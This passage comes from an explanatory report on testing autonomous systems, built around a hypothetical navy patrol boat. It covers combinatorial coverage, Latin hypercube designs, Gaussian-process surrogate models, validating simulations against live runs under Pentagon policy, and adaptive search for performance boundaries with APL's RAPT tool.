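The list includes both levels of every condition but only 19 of the 24 possible pairs (79 percent). No run combines rough water with fog, with heavy traffic, or with working navigation. Visibility and traffic also change together, so no run combines fog with light traffic or clear air with heavy traffic. Testers can use the missing pairs to decide which runs to add.

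Large test sets can also miss combinations. NIST researchers applied the measure to 7,489 tests that engineers had designed by judgment for a NASA spacecraft's software. Kuhn and colleagues report that coverage was reasonably strong, but some pairs were missing and covering all triples would have taken many more tests. In tests that engineers wrote by hand for the train maker Bombardier Transportation, average coverage was 78.6 percent for pairs, 57 percent for triples and 13 percent for six-way combinations.

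A coverage score also depends on how testers define the factors. *M³-Test* (2026), a paper on AI models that answer questions about pictures, gives an example in which testers alter both the image and the question. If they treat the altered images as levels of one factor and the altered questions as levels of another, covering all pairs means testing every altered image with every altered question. If they split each alteration into type and severity, they need fewer tests. Likewise, a boat tester who combines sea state and visibility into one nine-level "weather" factor needs at least 27 tests to cover its pairings with navigation, while one who keeps them separate can cover all pairs in nine. Both could report 100 percent pair coverage, but only the first is certain to have tried fog, rough water and jamming together.

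### Comparing training data with the place of use

Coverage of input conditions is particularly attractive for neural networks because they run the same code on every image and their behavior depends on what they learned in training. Some researchers have instead measured which combinations of neurons the tests activate. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this can require a lot of computation for large models. *M³-Test* cites evidence that raising neuron coverage does not necessarily find more defects, so it judges test sets by the failures they expose.

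*Coverage difference* is the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another. It requires only the data, so a navy could use it without access to the contractor's model. Suppose images from the waters where the patrol boat will operate contain 400 pairs of conditions, and 60 of those never appear in its training images. The coverage difference is 60/400, or 15 percent. Swapping the data sets can change the result. If the training images contain 500 pairs, 340 of them also appear in the images from the new waters and 160 do not, so the coverage difference is 160/500, or 32 percent.

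Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and Kacker tried this in 2021 on satellite images, some of which showed aircraft. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) had presented the problem, in which a model trained to detect aircraft in Southern California did significantly worse in Northern California. A model trained in the north did not lose performance in the south, even though it had learned from fewer images (10,849, compared with 21,151 for the southern model).

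The researchers described each image by 12 features with three levels each. Kuhn reports in his slides that 12 percent of the pairs of feature levels in the northern images were missing from the southern ones, but only 2 percent of the southern pairs were missing from the northern ones. The model trained on the southern images was therefore less prepared for the other region, even though its data set was larger. This plausibly explains the drop, but the evidence is one comparison between two regions. Kuhn says that much more work is needed to establish how differences in coverage relate to accuracy.

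Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, ran a more controlled experiment with images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dark the image was, and its position on a map of image types that a second neural network had produced. They then separated rotated images whose pairs of factor values had all appeared in the training data ("covered") from images with at least one new pair:

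| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network did worse on images containing pairs it had not seen in training, so testers can use coverage to find harder cases. A navy with a limited budget for live tests could use it to choose which sightings to stage. But even when every pair had appeared in training, accuracy was below half at 45 degrees, compared with 99 percent on upright digits.

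The result also depended heavily on the fourth factor, map position. Loops and darkness hardly change when a digit is rotated, and in early trials without map position, coverage had no correlation with error. Testers who leave out the condition that changed will get a falsely reassuring score. For instance, if the patrol boat's factors do not include the hull color of other vessels, moving the patrol boat to waters full of white boats will not change its score.

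The two experiments also differed in which direction of comparison was informative. For the aircraft images, it was the share of pairs in the new region that were missing from the training data. For the digits, that share stayed between 5 and 10 percent while accuracy fell from 95 to 17 percent. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, followed the fall in accuracy much more closely, rising from 4 to 28 percent. Until researchers can explain this difference, a program would be unwise to adopt either number as a pass mark.

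Later results have also been mixed. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses coverage difference to choose which images people should label next, and it cites earlier results in which data sets with greater coverage produced better models. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that such measures are much more useful on some data sets than on others.

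One reason may be that coverage counts a combination as present even if it appears only once, while a model learns from repetition. One foggy image with a kayak among 20,000 would cover that pair but teach the model little. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how often each combination appears. In a pilot study with one public data set and several older types of learning algorithm, they found that uneven frequencies sometimes hurt performance and sometimes improved it. Adding more data did not always remove the effect, and standard measures of feature importance did not predict it. *TestifAI* (2026) criticizes combinatorial methods for neural networks more broadly, arguing that they aim for diverse inputs and coverage but do not model how combinations of conditions affect the network's behavior.

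### Random behavior and correct answers

A covering array guarantees only one run of each combination, and Cody and colleagues warn that this may not be enough for machine learning. If the patrol boat fails in 30 percent of encounters with fog and jamming, testers need nine runs under those conditions for a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Repeating the nine-test array nine times takes 81 runs, as many as the full factorial. The full factorial also includes every pair nine times and adds all the three-way and four-way combinations, so random behavior removes the array's advantage when there are few factors.

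The advantage remains with 20 factors, where nine repeats of the 51-test array take 459 runs, a tiny share of the possible settings. Using nine different arrays would be better than repeating one, because each pair would then occur alongside different levels of the other 18 factors. Either approach would probably miss rare failures. If the boat fails in 1 percent of encounters with a particular pair of conditions, testers need about 300 tries at that pair for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

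Ordinary covering arrays also do not account for the order of events, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cautioned that they may work less well for real-time software that depends on that order. NIST has a tool for arrays of event sequences. Two runs cover every pair of events in both orders, however many events there are, if the second run reverses the first. Covering every order of three or more events takes more runs, and none of these arrays varies the time between events.

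Finally, someone has to decide whether each result is correct. The collision-avoidance experiment used a mathematical model to check every answer, which made it possible to score 11,018 tests on each of 28 programs. No such model exists for most of what a patrol boat does. A computer can check whether the boat kept 200 meters away from other vessels, but it is much harder to write a rule for whether the boat should have broken off pursuit of a suspicious vessel in thickening fog. Experienced sailors could judge nine such encounters, but asking them to judge 6,015 would be unrealistic.

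## Simulation experiments with space-filling designs and surrogate models

The collision-avoidance experiment missed a changed threshold because the threshold fell between two tested values. Covering arrays can miss such changes too, because they reduce a continuous condition such as visibility to a few levels. In a simulation, testers can set visibility to any value, and they can often do hundreds or thousands of runs. They can spread these runs evenly through the factor space and fit a surrogate model, which predicts the response at settings they have not simulated.

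A surrogate is also useful when the simulation is slow or hard to access. *Metamodeling Techniques for Verification and Validation of Modeling and Simulation Data* (Haman and Miller, 2022), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a Navy torpedo simulator that takes up a large room of computers and runs in real time, connected to a torpedo's motherboard. A formula fitted to the simulator's results, giving the probability of a hit, would be short enough to send in a brief email.

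### Why repeated runs add nothing

Repeating a live encounter gives a slightly different distance each time, so testers can measure how much results vary. A deterministic simulation gives the same result whenever the settings are the same, so repeating a run adds no information. A factorial design can also produce repeats when some of its factors have no effect. If testers simulate the patrol boat's 16-run factorial and only visibility turns out to matter, they will have computed two results eight times each. A design with 16 different visibilities would have given them 16 points on the curve of distance against visibility.

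Not every simulation is deterministic. Many include random waves or sensor noise, though the computer reproduces these exactly if it starts from the same "seed" number. Simulations that include real hardware or human operators can vary regardless of the seed. Wojton, Avery and colleagues (2019), in *Handbook on Statistical Design and Analysis*, the institute's handbook on validating simulations, match the design to the amount of randomness:

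| Randomness in the simulation | Design for comparing it with live runs | Design for exploring the factor space |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hybrid | Space-filling |
| Low | Classical | Hybrid |
| High, as with human operators | Classical, with repeats | Classical, with repeats |

Hybrid designs combine space-filling designs with classical ones, such as factorials. When results vary a lot by chance, runs at the extremes of each factor give the most precise estimates of its effect. When results vary little, the bigger risk is assuming the wrong shape for the curve between the extremes, which runs throughout the space protect against.

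### Building a Latin hypercube

A Latin hypercube divides the range of each factor into as many equal intervals as there are runs and uses each interval exactly once. For five simulated encounters, testers could divide visibility from 0 to 2,000 meters into steps of 400 meters, wave height from 0 to 2.5 meters into steps of half a meter, and the other vessel's speed from 0 to 20 knots into steps of four knots. They take the midpoint of each interval, list the visibilities in order and shuffle the other two columns:

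| Run | Visibility | Wave height | Speed of other vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 m | 0.75 m | 2 knots |
| 2 | 600 m | 2.25 m | 14 knots |
| 3 | 1,000 m | 1.25 m | 18 knots |
| 4 | 1,400 m | 0.25 m | 10 knots |
| 5 | 1,800 m | 1.75 m | 6 knots |

Some shuffles are much better than others. If the wave heights also ran from lowest to highest, the table would still be a Latin hypercube, but waves and visibility would increase together and analysts could not separate their effects. In the table above, the correlation between those two columns is zero. Speed has a correlation of 0.1 with visibility and 0.3 with wave height. No ordering of the five speeds is uncorrelated with both, so the design is only *nearly orthogonal*. More runs allow more orderings, so a computer can usually find one with smaller correlations.

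A *maximin* design makes the smallest distance between any two runs as large as possible. The closest runs in the table are 2.2 intervals apart in visibility and wave height, but would be only 1.4 apart if both columns ran in order. A design chosen for distance alone tends to have runs in regular patterns, so many of them nearly coincide once a factor turns out not to matter. Designers therefore often look for the Latin hypercube with the largest minimum distance. Haman and Miller prefer the related MaxPro criterion, which favors designs whose runs stay well separated when any of the factors drop out.

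These methods need a distance between settings, but working, intermittent and jammed satellite navigation have no natural distance between them. A *sliced* Latin hypercube gives each state its own set of runs. With 12 runs, each state gets four, one in each of four wide visibility intervals, and the full set has one run in each of 12 narrower intervals. Each combination of categorical settings needs its own slice, so six two-level factors would need 64. Haman and Miller avoid this by using only the combinations in a fractional factorial, then using a program to adjust the design and improve its spacing.

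Another method, *fast flexible filling*, handles forbidden combinations of settings. A program scatters many random points over the permitted settings, groups them into clusters and places one run at the center of each cluster. If the boat must never go out in both thick fog and high waves, the program generates no points that combine the two.

### Predicting between the runs

For a deterministic simulation with a continuous response, Haman and Miller recommend a surrogate called a *Gaussian process*. It rests on the assumption that similar settings give similar results. Analysts express this as a covariance, which measures how strongly two results vary together. A common choice is

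K(r) = τ² exp(−r²/λ),

where r is the distance between two settings, τ is the typical size of the variation in the response, and λ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance.

Suppose three simulated encounters, at visibilities of 1, 2 and 3 kilometers, gave closest distances of 240, 300 and 330 meters, and testers want to predict the closest distance at 1.5 kilometers. With τ = 50 meters and λ = 1.44 square kilometers, results at visibilities one kilometer apart have a correlation of 0.5, and those two kilometers apart about 0.06.

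Let **y** be the list of simulated responses minus their average, **Σ** the table of covariances between the runs, and **c** the list of covariances between the new setting and each run. Then

predicted mean = average + **c**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**y**

predicted variance = τ² − **c**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹**c**.

The new setting has correlations of 0.841, 0.841 and 0.210 with the three runs. Solving the equations gives the runs weights of 0.523, 0.654 and −0.149. Their average response is 290 meters, so **y** is −50, 10 and 40, and the predicted mean is

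290 + 0.523 × (−50) + 0.654 × 10 − 0.149 × 40 = 264 meters.

The variance is 0.0415 × 50², which makes the standard deviation about 10 meters and the 95 percent interval 244 to 284 meters.

At 2 kilometers, the surrogate predicts 300 meters with no uncertainty, because the simulation has already been run there and would give the same answer again. At 4.5 kilometers, well beyond the last run, it predicts 297 meters with an interval from about 202 to 392. The formula contains nothing about how cameras or fog work, so the prediction returns toward the average far from any run.

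Analysts usually choose the values of τ and λ that make the simulated results most probable. The interval then leaves out the uncertainty in those values, but analysts can include it by repeating the calculation with many plausible pairs. If the simulation is slightly random, they add a small noise term, called a nugget, so that the curve doesn't have to pass through every result. For more random simulations, Haman and Miller recommend a *generalized additive model*, which adds together a smooth curve for each factor. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as a Probabilistic Metamodel for Combat Simulation* (Kelleher, 2014), from the Air Force's graduate school, instead uses a network of probabilities that change over time as its surrogate.

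### When behavior jumps

The assumption that similar settings give similar results fails where software switches from one behavior to another. Suppose the simulated boat relies on radar when visibility is below 2.1 kilometers and on cameras when visibility is higher. It passes other vessels at 90 meters with radar and at 300 meters with cameras. Runs with visibility of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilometers therefore give passing distances of 90, 90, 300 and 300 meters.

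With the same λ and a τ of 105 meters, the Gaussian process predicts 195 meters at a visibility of 2.5 kilometers, with a 95 percent interval from 160 to 230. The simulation would give 300 meters there, and it never gives a result inside that interval. The Gaussian process also predicts 57 meters at 1.5 kilometers and 333 meters at 3.5, although the simulated distance is constant on each side of the jump.

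A smaller λ would widen the interval around the jump, but also the intervals everywhere else. Haman and Miller acknowledge that standard covariance formulas are unsuitable when the response varies more in one region than in another, but their paper does not address the problem.

If testers know where the software switches, for example from a log of which sensor it used, they can fit a separate surrogate on each side. A decision tree instead divides the space with yes-or-no questions. From these four runs, it would probably split visibility at 2.5 kilometers and predict 90 meters for values below the split and 300 meters for values above it. It would then be wrong only between 2.1 and 2.5 kilometers. Analysts can also train a classifier to predict which behavior the software will use, then fit a smooth surrogate for each behavior.

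For categorical responses, such as hit or miss, Haman and Miller recommend decision trees or copying the result of the nearest run. In their example of a fictitious gun, both methods reproduce every simulated hit and miss but disagree about large areas between the runs. Agreement with the existing runs is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate has the boundary between hits and misses in the right place. More runs near the boundary would help, and testers can use the surrogate to choose them.

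### Finding out which factors matter

Because a surrogate takes almost no time to run, analysts can use it to calculate how much each factor contributes to the variation in the response. This is *sensitivity analysis*. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) includes an example with made-up data that is simple enough to work through by hand. An aircraft's missile warning system must detect a threat and hand it over to a countermeasure within 500 milliseconds. The experiment has 22 runs, covering all 16 combinations of high and low altitude, range, aircraft speed and background clutter, plus six runs in the middle. The fitted equation for the handover time in milliseconds is approximately

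409.3 + 29.4A + 38.9B − 10.1C + 9.9D + 20.1AB − 14.1AD,

where A is altitude, B range, C speed and D clutter, each running from −1 to +1.

If the factors vary independently and evenly over their ranges, each single-factor term contributes a third of its squared coefficient to the variance, and each interaction contributes a ninth. Range then accounts for 55 percent of the variance, altitude for 31 percent, speed and clutter for about 4 percent each, and the interactions for the rest.

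At high altitude, long range and low clutter, speed determines whether the system meets its requirement, because the equation gives 512 milliseconds for a slow aircraft and 492 for a fast one. An analyst who dropped speed from later tests because of the figures above would overlook this effect. Analysts should therefore also calculate how each factor changes the chance of missing the requirement. The Department of Defense advises testers to collect more live data on the factors that strongly affect a simulation's response and less on those that do not.

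### How many runs a surrogate needs

The same guidebook suggests starting with ten runs per factor, so 20 continuous factors would need 200 runs. Categorical factors multiply the number of runs. Eight continuous factors combined with three states of satellite navigation and three of the radio link would need 10 × 8 × 9 = 720 runs. Testers need more runs if the response changes rapidly.

The factor space grows much faster than this rule does, and most of a space with many factors is near an edge, where a surrogate has fewer nearby runs to fit. With 20 factors, 88 percent of all settings have at least one factor in the top or bottom 5 percent of its range.

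Ten runs per factor can be enough if the response is smooth and a few factors dominate. But suppose the boat fails only when each of three factors is within a particular tenth of its range. Those settings make up one-thousandth of the space, and 200 scattered runs have about an 82 percent chance of missing them. A surrogate fitted to runs that missed them would not reveal the failure. Testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

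In its guidebook on autonomous systems, DoD recommends dividing the space into regions, replacing related factors with fewer combined ones, or making more runs. It also suggests dividing the simulation into components, fitting a surrogate to each, and linking the surrogates. For the patrol boat, one surrogate might predict from the weather how far away the boat detects another vessel, and a second might use that range and the traffic to predict how close the two vessels come. Each would need fewer factors, but an error in the first, such as overestimating the detection range in mist by 100 meters, would carry over to the second. Testers also have to refit the surrogates when developers change the simulation.

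### A trial with paper planes

Access to weapon simulations is usually restricted, so Haman and Miller demonstrated their methods on a paper plane simulator that anyone can run. They tested three plane designs, varying the launch speed from 1 to 12 meters per second and the launch angle from 60 degrees below horizontal to 60 degrees above. A sliced Latin hypercube with 300 runs covered all three factors.

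They fitted a separate Gaussian process to the flight distances for each design. Distance varied smoothly for the dart, but the surfaces for the other two designs had ridges. The surface for one of these designs, which once held a world record, had more than one peak, so quite different throws could each go farther than any throw similar to them. A two-level factorial would have shown none of this. The prediction intervals were widest near the edges of the input space.

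The researchers then added random errors to each launch, with standard deviations of 1 meter per second and 15 degrees, and fitted a generalized additive model. They checked the model on 150 new runs, because a surrogate can match the runs used to build it and still predict badly. The typical error was 1.7 meters, and the model explained 82 percent of the variation in distance. It did not capture how the amount of scatter differed between conditions.

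The trial shows that the procedure can find curves and peaks that testers did not expect. But a paper plane's flight follows four equations, while the patrol boat's software may switch abruptly between sensors or maneuvers. The boat's surrogate could easily need many more runs and still be less accurate.

### Comparing the simulation with live runs

A surrogate inherits the simulation's errors. If it were fitted to the earlier simulation whose radar works too well in heavy rain, it would predict safe passes in rain, perhaps with a narrow interval. That interval reflects only uncertainty about the simulation's output. Haman and Miller call a surrogate "a surrogate of a surrogate" and say it will never replace live testing.

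The handbook by Wojton and colleagues sets out nine steps for checking a simulation. Testers first write down what they will use it for, choose the responses and factors, decide how much disagreement with reality they would accept, and estimate how much data they need. Deciding on the acceptable disagreement this early makes it harder to excuse a poor match later. Testers then alternate between simulation and live tests, correcting the model after each round. Finally, they check that the program does what its designers intended (verification), compare its results with live data (validation), and judge whether it is good enough for its purpose.

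Live data are scarce for the same reasons that testers turn to simulation. Freeman and Avery (2017), in *Statistical Techniques for Modeling and Simulation Validation*, list cost, safety and a shortage of realistic threats as the reasons. With few live runs, a standard statistical test may find no significant difference even when the simulation is badly wrong. In an example from the department's simulation guidebook, 8 of 22 simulated runs and 1 of 4 live runs succeed. The test finds no significant difference, but with only four live runs, it would have found one at the 5 percent level only if all four had succeeded.

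An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof by requiring testers to show that the difference is smaller than a limit they have set. Suppose the navy will accept an error of 50 meters in the boat's simulated average distance, and live results have a standard deviation of 60 meters. With four live runs at 5 percent significance, the live average would have to be within a meter of the simulated one to pass. With 16 runs, it could differ by up to 25 meters. Equivalence tests therefore need more live data, which may be one reason to avoid them, but the extra data also makes a simulation that passes easier to trust.

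Testers also need to know where a simulation is wrong. They can analyze live and simulated runs together and treat the source of each result, live or simulated, as another factor. If the simulation predicts 400 meters in clear air and 340 in fog, and live runs average 395 and 250, the source interacts with visibility. The developers could then examine how the simulation represents fog. An older practice is to check whether each live result falls within the spread of the simulated ones. The Department of Defense advises against this because it does not identify the conditions in which the simulation performs poorly. A bad simulation can also pass this check because its results vary so widely that the live results fall within them.

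A simulation can match the average of live results without matching their variability. If live passes average 300 meters with a standard deviation of 60, about 5 percent come closer than 200 meters. A simulation with the same average and a standard deviation of 20 would almost never produce such a pass. The autonomy guidebook therefore tells testers to compare variability as well as averages.

Some uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as the power of an enemy's jammer, and more simulation runs do not reduce it. The simulation guidebook recommends nested sampling for this kind of uncertainty. Testers pick a possible jammer power, simulate many encounters at that power, and repeat for other values. They might then report that the boat's chance of a pass under 200 meters is between 5 and 30 percent, depending on the jammer's power.

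The guidebook also describes Model Validation Levels, which score simulations from 0 to 9. The score combines how closely the simulation agrees with other evidence, how authoritative that evidence is, and how much of the intended range it covers. A simulation checked only against laboratory tests of components cannot score above 3. One part of the score measures agreement from 0 to 1 in each set of conditions. In the fog example, if live and simulated results both have a standard deviation of 60 meters, agreement is 0.32 in fog and almost 1 in clear air. The average of 0.66 would hide the poor agreement in fog, so testers should look at the separate scores too.

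It is also uncertain how well validation methods work. *Evaluation Framework for Assessing Validation Methods on Modeling and Simulation Models* describes a framework that engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built to measure this. They report that rigorous validation remains difficult in practice, although policy increasingly calls for it.

### Pentagon policy on simulations

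The policy is fairly new. McGinnity and Freeman wrote in *Statistical Design and Validation of Modeling and Simulation* (October 2015) that the department had little or no guidance on the science of validating the models used in operational tests. The testing office told evaluators in a March 2016 memo to vary the important factors strategically. In January 2017, the office added that evaluators should use surrogate models to understand a simulation's results across the operational space, including areas without live data.

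In December 2024 the office replaced both memos with a binding manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual makes each service's operational test agency responsible for accrediting simulations, or officially accepting them for a specific use. The agency has to set the acceptable uncertainty at the start. Testers then follow a cycle of "predict, live test, refine", in which they can use live results from any stage of development to improve the simulation.

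Under the manual, an agency may not accredit a simulation until testers have validated it for the intended region of the operational envelope. Validation is hardest where simulation would be most useful. A navy might want to simulate its patrol boat in 2.5-meter waves because live runs there are too dangerous, but without those runs it has no direct evidence that the simulation is accurate. The simulation guidebook suggests extrapolating statistically from milder conditions and asking experts whether the result is plausible. Experts can draw on long experience to judge how waves affect a hull, but they have much less experience of how new software reacts when spray covers the cameras.

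Testers can reduce that problem by running the boat's actual software inside the simulation, as the autonomy guidebook recommends where practical. The navy may have to negotiate access to the software in its contract. The guidebook also recommends government-owned simulations, so that the developer does not control the evidence about its own product. Even then, the simulated sensors may supply cleaner data than real ones, and simulated vessels may react differently from real crews. The guidebook calls such differences the "reality gap" and warns that overreliance on simulation may lead to unexpected performance problems in real use.

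## Adaptive search for the boundaries of performance

A space-filling design samples conditions where the patrol boat always passes safely as densely as those where its behavior changes. Adaptive search uses the results of each batch of simulations to choose the next, so more runs fall near those changes. Testers can then run a few of the most revealing scenarios at sea.

### Where another run teaches the most

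Suppose the boat keeps its distance in 99 percent of encounters with a single slow vessel in clear air. Testers will learn little from another run in those conditions because it will almost certainly be a pass. A result with a 99 percent chance of being a pass carries 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a result that is equally likely to be a pass or a fail. Runs that the boat is almost sure to fail are just as uninformative.

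Mullins (2018) applies similar reasoning to live tests in the University of Maryland dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*. Live tests are most valuable near a performance boundary, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in the vehicle's behavior. Testing only the worst conditions could miss changes in behavior that occur in milder ones. Scenarios near a boundary are also the most sensitive to software changes, so testers can rerun them to compare a new version of the software with the old one.

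DoD recommends the practice in section 5.4.5 of its 2025 guidebook (printed page 152), under the heading "Automated Outlier Search and Boundary Testing." Outlier tools flag results that lie far from the rest, such as one pass at 15 meters among hundreds at about 300 meters. Boundary tools find where a model's output changes rapidly. According to the guidebook, these tools cover large test spaces effectively, even when testers do not fully understand the AI, and identify areas for live testing. The guidebook lists two drawbacks: the need for a sufficiently representative simulation and the cost of connecting it to statistical software. It does not state how many factors the tools can handle or how many runs they need.

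The first tool it lists is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), scenario-search software from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). Mullins developed its search methods with Paul Stankiewicz, Satyandra Gupta and others.

### How RAPT chooses its runs

Testers first choose which parts of a scenario will vary, such as the positions of obstacles or the battery's starting charge, and over what ranges. They also decide how to score a mission, using only results measurable from outside the vehicle, such as whether it reached a waypoint. RAPT treats the vehicle's software as a black box, so it doesn't need access to the code.

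RAPT then simulates a first batch of randomly chosen scenarios and fits a surrogate model to the results. It generates many new scenarios at random, scores each one by how informative it is likely to be, and simulates the highest scorers. It refits the surrogate after each batch and repeats these steps until it has used its budget of runs.

Mullins tried two scoring rules. The first uses a Gaussian process, the surrogate that predicts a mean and an uncertainty at every setting:

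score = |∇μ|ᵍ × σᵛ,

where |∇μ| is the slope of the predicted mean, σ is the uncertainty, and testers choose the powers g and v. A larger g sends more runs to places where the prediction is steep, and a larger v sends more to places with few runs nearby. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take about 1,000 times as long.

The second rule avoids that cost by looking only at the K runs nearest to the proposed one:

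score = sᵍ × dᵛ,

where s measures how much the results of those neighbors differ and d is their average distance from the proposed run. If the results are categories, such as pass and fail, s is the share of pairs of neighbors that fall in different categories. With two passes and one failure among three neighbors, two of the three pairs differ, so s is 0.67.

Once the runs are complete, RAPT groups them into *performance modes*, distinct kinds of outcome such as finishing the mission, hitting an obstacle or going home early. When the scores are continuous, a clustering program finds the groups without needing their number in advance. RAPT then looks for *boundary pairs*, which are two scenarios in different modes, each the closest to the other among the scenarios in its own mode. It keeps the closest pairs and shows testers which factors differ within each pair, as a clue to what changed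 the vehicle's behavior.

### One step for the patrol boat

Suppose testers vary the speed of another vessel from 0 to 20 knots and its crossing angle from 0 to 180 degrees. A pass at 200 meters or more is safe, and anything less is too close. The first five simulated encounters, with made-up results, are:

| Run | Speed | Crossing angle | Closest distance | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 knots | 45° | 380 m | safe |
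| 2 | 4 knots | 135° | 360 m | safe |
| 3 | 10 knots | 90° | 330 m | safe |
| 4 | 16 knots | 45° | 300 m | safe |
| 5 | 16 knots | 135° | 90 m | too close |

Knots and degrees are not comparable, so the program first converts each factor to a scale from 0 to 1. A speed of 4 knots becomes 0.2 and an angle of 45 degrees becomes 0.25. It then scores three proposed runs with the nearest-neighbor rule, using three neighbors, the standard deviation of their results as s, and g and v both equal to 1:

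| Proposed run | Nearest runs | Average distance (d) | Spread of results (s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 knots, 90° | 1, 2, 3 | 0.27 | 25 m | 6.7 |
| 2 knots, 18° | 1, 2, 3 | 0.47 | 25 m | 11.8 |
| 16 knots, 90° | 3, 4, 5 | 0.27 | 131 m | 34.9 |

The second proposal ranks above the first because it lies in an emptier part of the factor space. The third ranks well above both because its neighboring runs had different outcomes. Suppose the program simulates the third proposal and the boat passes at 110 meters. That run and run 4 form a boundary pair, since they have the same speed but different modes. At 16 knots, the boundary lies between crossing angles of 45 and 90 degrees, and a run at about 68 degrees would halve the gap.

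### Tests on known boundaries

To check the method, researchers need problems whose boundaries they already know. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes three artificial functions for this purpose. One has two inputs and a surface with peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs. The other two, one with two inputs and one with three, divide the space into flat plates with sharp edges.

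In the dissertation, Mullins compared both scoring rules with a Sobol sequence, a standard space-filling design, and with LOLA-Voronoi, an established adaptive method. LOLA-Voronoi also puts extra runs where the response is steep, but its aim is to make the surrogate accurate everywhere. The results for the two plate functions were:

| Method | Runs to cover 90% of the boundary, two inputs | Runs to cover 90% of the boundary, three inputs | Share of 3,000 runs near the boundary, three inputs | Computing time, three inputs |
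|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol sequence | 1,100 | 26,200 | 3.5% | 0.2 s |
| LOLA-Voronoi | 960 | not given | 4.2% | 246 s |
| Gaussian process rule | 600 | 21,300 | 7.4% | 33 s |
| Nearest-neighbor rule | 500 | 12,100 | 12.2% | 2 s |

The nearest-neighbor rule needed slightly less than half as many runs as the space-filling design, with either two or three inputs. (The dissertation also gives accuracy figures for the two functions with two inputs, but they are almost identical for two very different surfaces, which looks like a copying error.)

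Mullins then applied the nearest-neighbor rule to a simulated uncrewed underwater vehicle. In an area three kilometers square, the vehicle had to visit three survey areas, surface in a transmission area during a set period, and return to a recovery point while avoiding obstacles and a no-go area. The scenarios varied 18 factors, including the start time, which determined the tide. APL wrote the vehicle's software and deliberately designed it to make poor decisions, to produce a good mix of outcomes. Each mission fell into one of four modes, depending on whether the vehicle met all the mission goals and whether it followed all the safety rules.

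The space-filling design produced about 850,000 valid runs and the adaptive search about 883,000. The adaptive search put 20 percent fewer runs on the most common boundary and at least 50 percent more on each of the others, so testers had many more examples of rare changes in outcome. But its runs were on average only about 10 percent closer to a boundary. By Mullins's conversion, scenarios only 0.01 apart could still differ by 27 minutes in start time or 457 meters in the position of an obstacle.

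Some pairs were still informative. In one, both vehicles failed to get around a barrier and turned toward the transmission area. The vehicle with the shorter transmission period turned back sooner and saved enough fuel to complete its mission. It then became trapped between the barriers and the no-go area, and as its fuel ran low, its own safety rules sent it through the no-go area to get home. The other vehicle stayed out of the no-go area but did not complete the mission. A tester who saw only that vehicle might have blamed the barrier and missed the effect of the transmission period.

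### Why many factors defeat the search

The boundary between two modes has one dimension fewer than the factor space, so it is a line with two factors and a surface with three. Marking it with points a tenth of each factor's range apart takes about 10 points for a line, 100 for a surface, and 10ᵈ⁻¹ for d factors. Filling the whole space at the same spacing takes about 10ᵈ points. Even a search that placed every run on the boundary would therefore reduce the number of runs only by a factor of about ten.

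With the underwater vehicle's 18 factors, covering the boundary alone would take about 10¹⁷ points. Even if all 883,000 runs had landed exactly on it, neighboring points would have been almost half of each factor's range apart. The search could therefore find many places where the vehicle's behavior changes, but could not map the whole boundary.

The task is much easier if most factors have little effect. Mullins's scaled version of the search fits a decision tree to the results, estimates how much each factor matters, and shrinks the scale of the unimportant ones, so two scenarios that differ only in an unimportant factor count as close neighbors. To test this, Mullins added up to ten irrelevant inputs to the three-input plate function. The unscaled search lost about 90 percent of its precision and did little better than the space-filling design, while the scaled search lost about 15 percent.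 If only five of the 18 factors affected a boundary, about 10,000 well-placed points could mark it.

The scaling could also make the search miss boundaries. Suppose jamming has almost no effect on the patrol boat except in thick fog, and the first batch contains few foggy runs. The tree would assign jamming low importance, and the search would treat a jammed run and an unjammed one as near duplicates. Testers can reduce this risk by choosing some runs in every batch at random and recalculating each factor's importance as results come in.

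Civilian researchers have had good results with simpler scenarios. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Performance Boundary Identification of Highly Automated Vehicles*, simulated three vehicles following one another. They divided the factor space into regions and took more samples where the surrogate was inaccurate or the results varied widely. After simulating 4 percent of the possible scenarios, they moved step by step down the surrogate's slope toward less safe conditions. The boundary they found enclosed 97.42 percent of the collision scenarios and wrongly included 0.29 percent of the safe ones. But the driving software was a standard formula for following the car ahead, which probably responds much more smoothly than a system that recognizes objects and chooses among maneuvers.

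### Random results and the choice of live tests

When the same scenario can end in different ways, the boundary becomes a band in which either outcome is possible. Mullins tested the search under this condition by blurring the edges of the two-input plate function. The search outperformed the space-filling design until the standard deviation of the blur reached 0.35, more than three times the distance at which Mullins counted a run as near the boundary. At that point the whole space was so noisy that the search spread its runs evenly.

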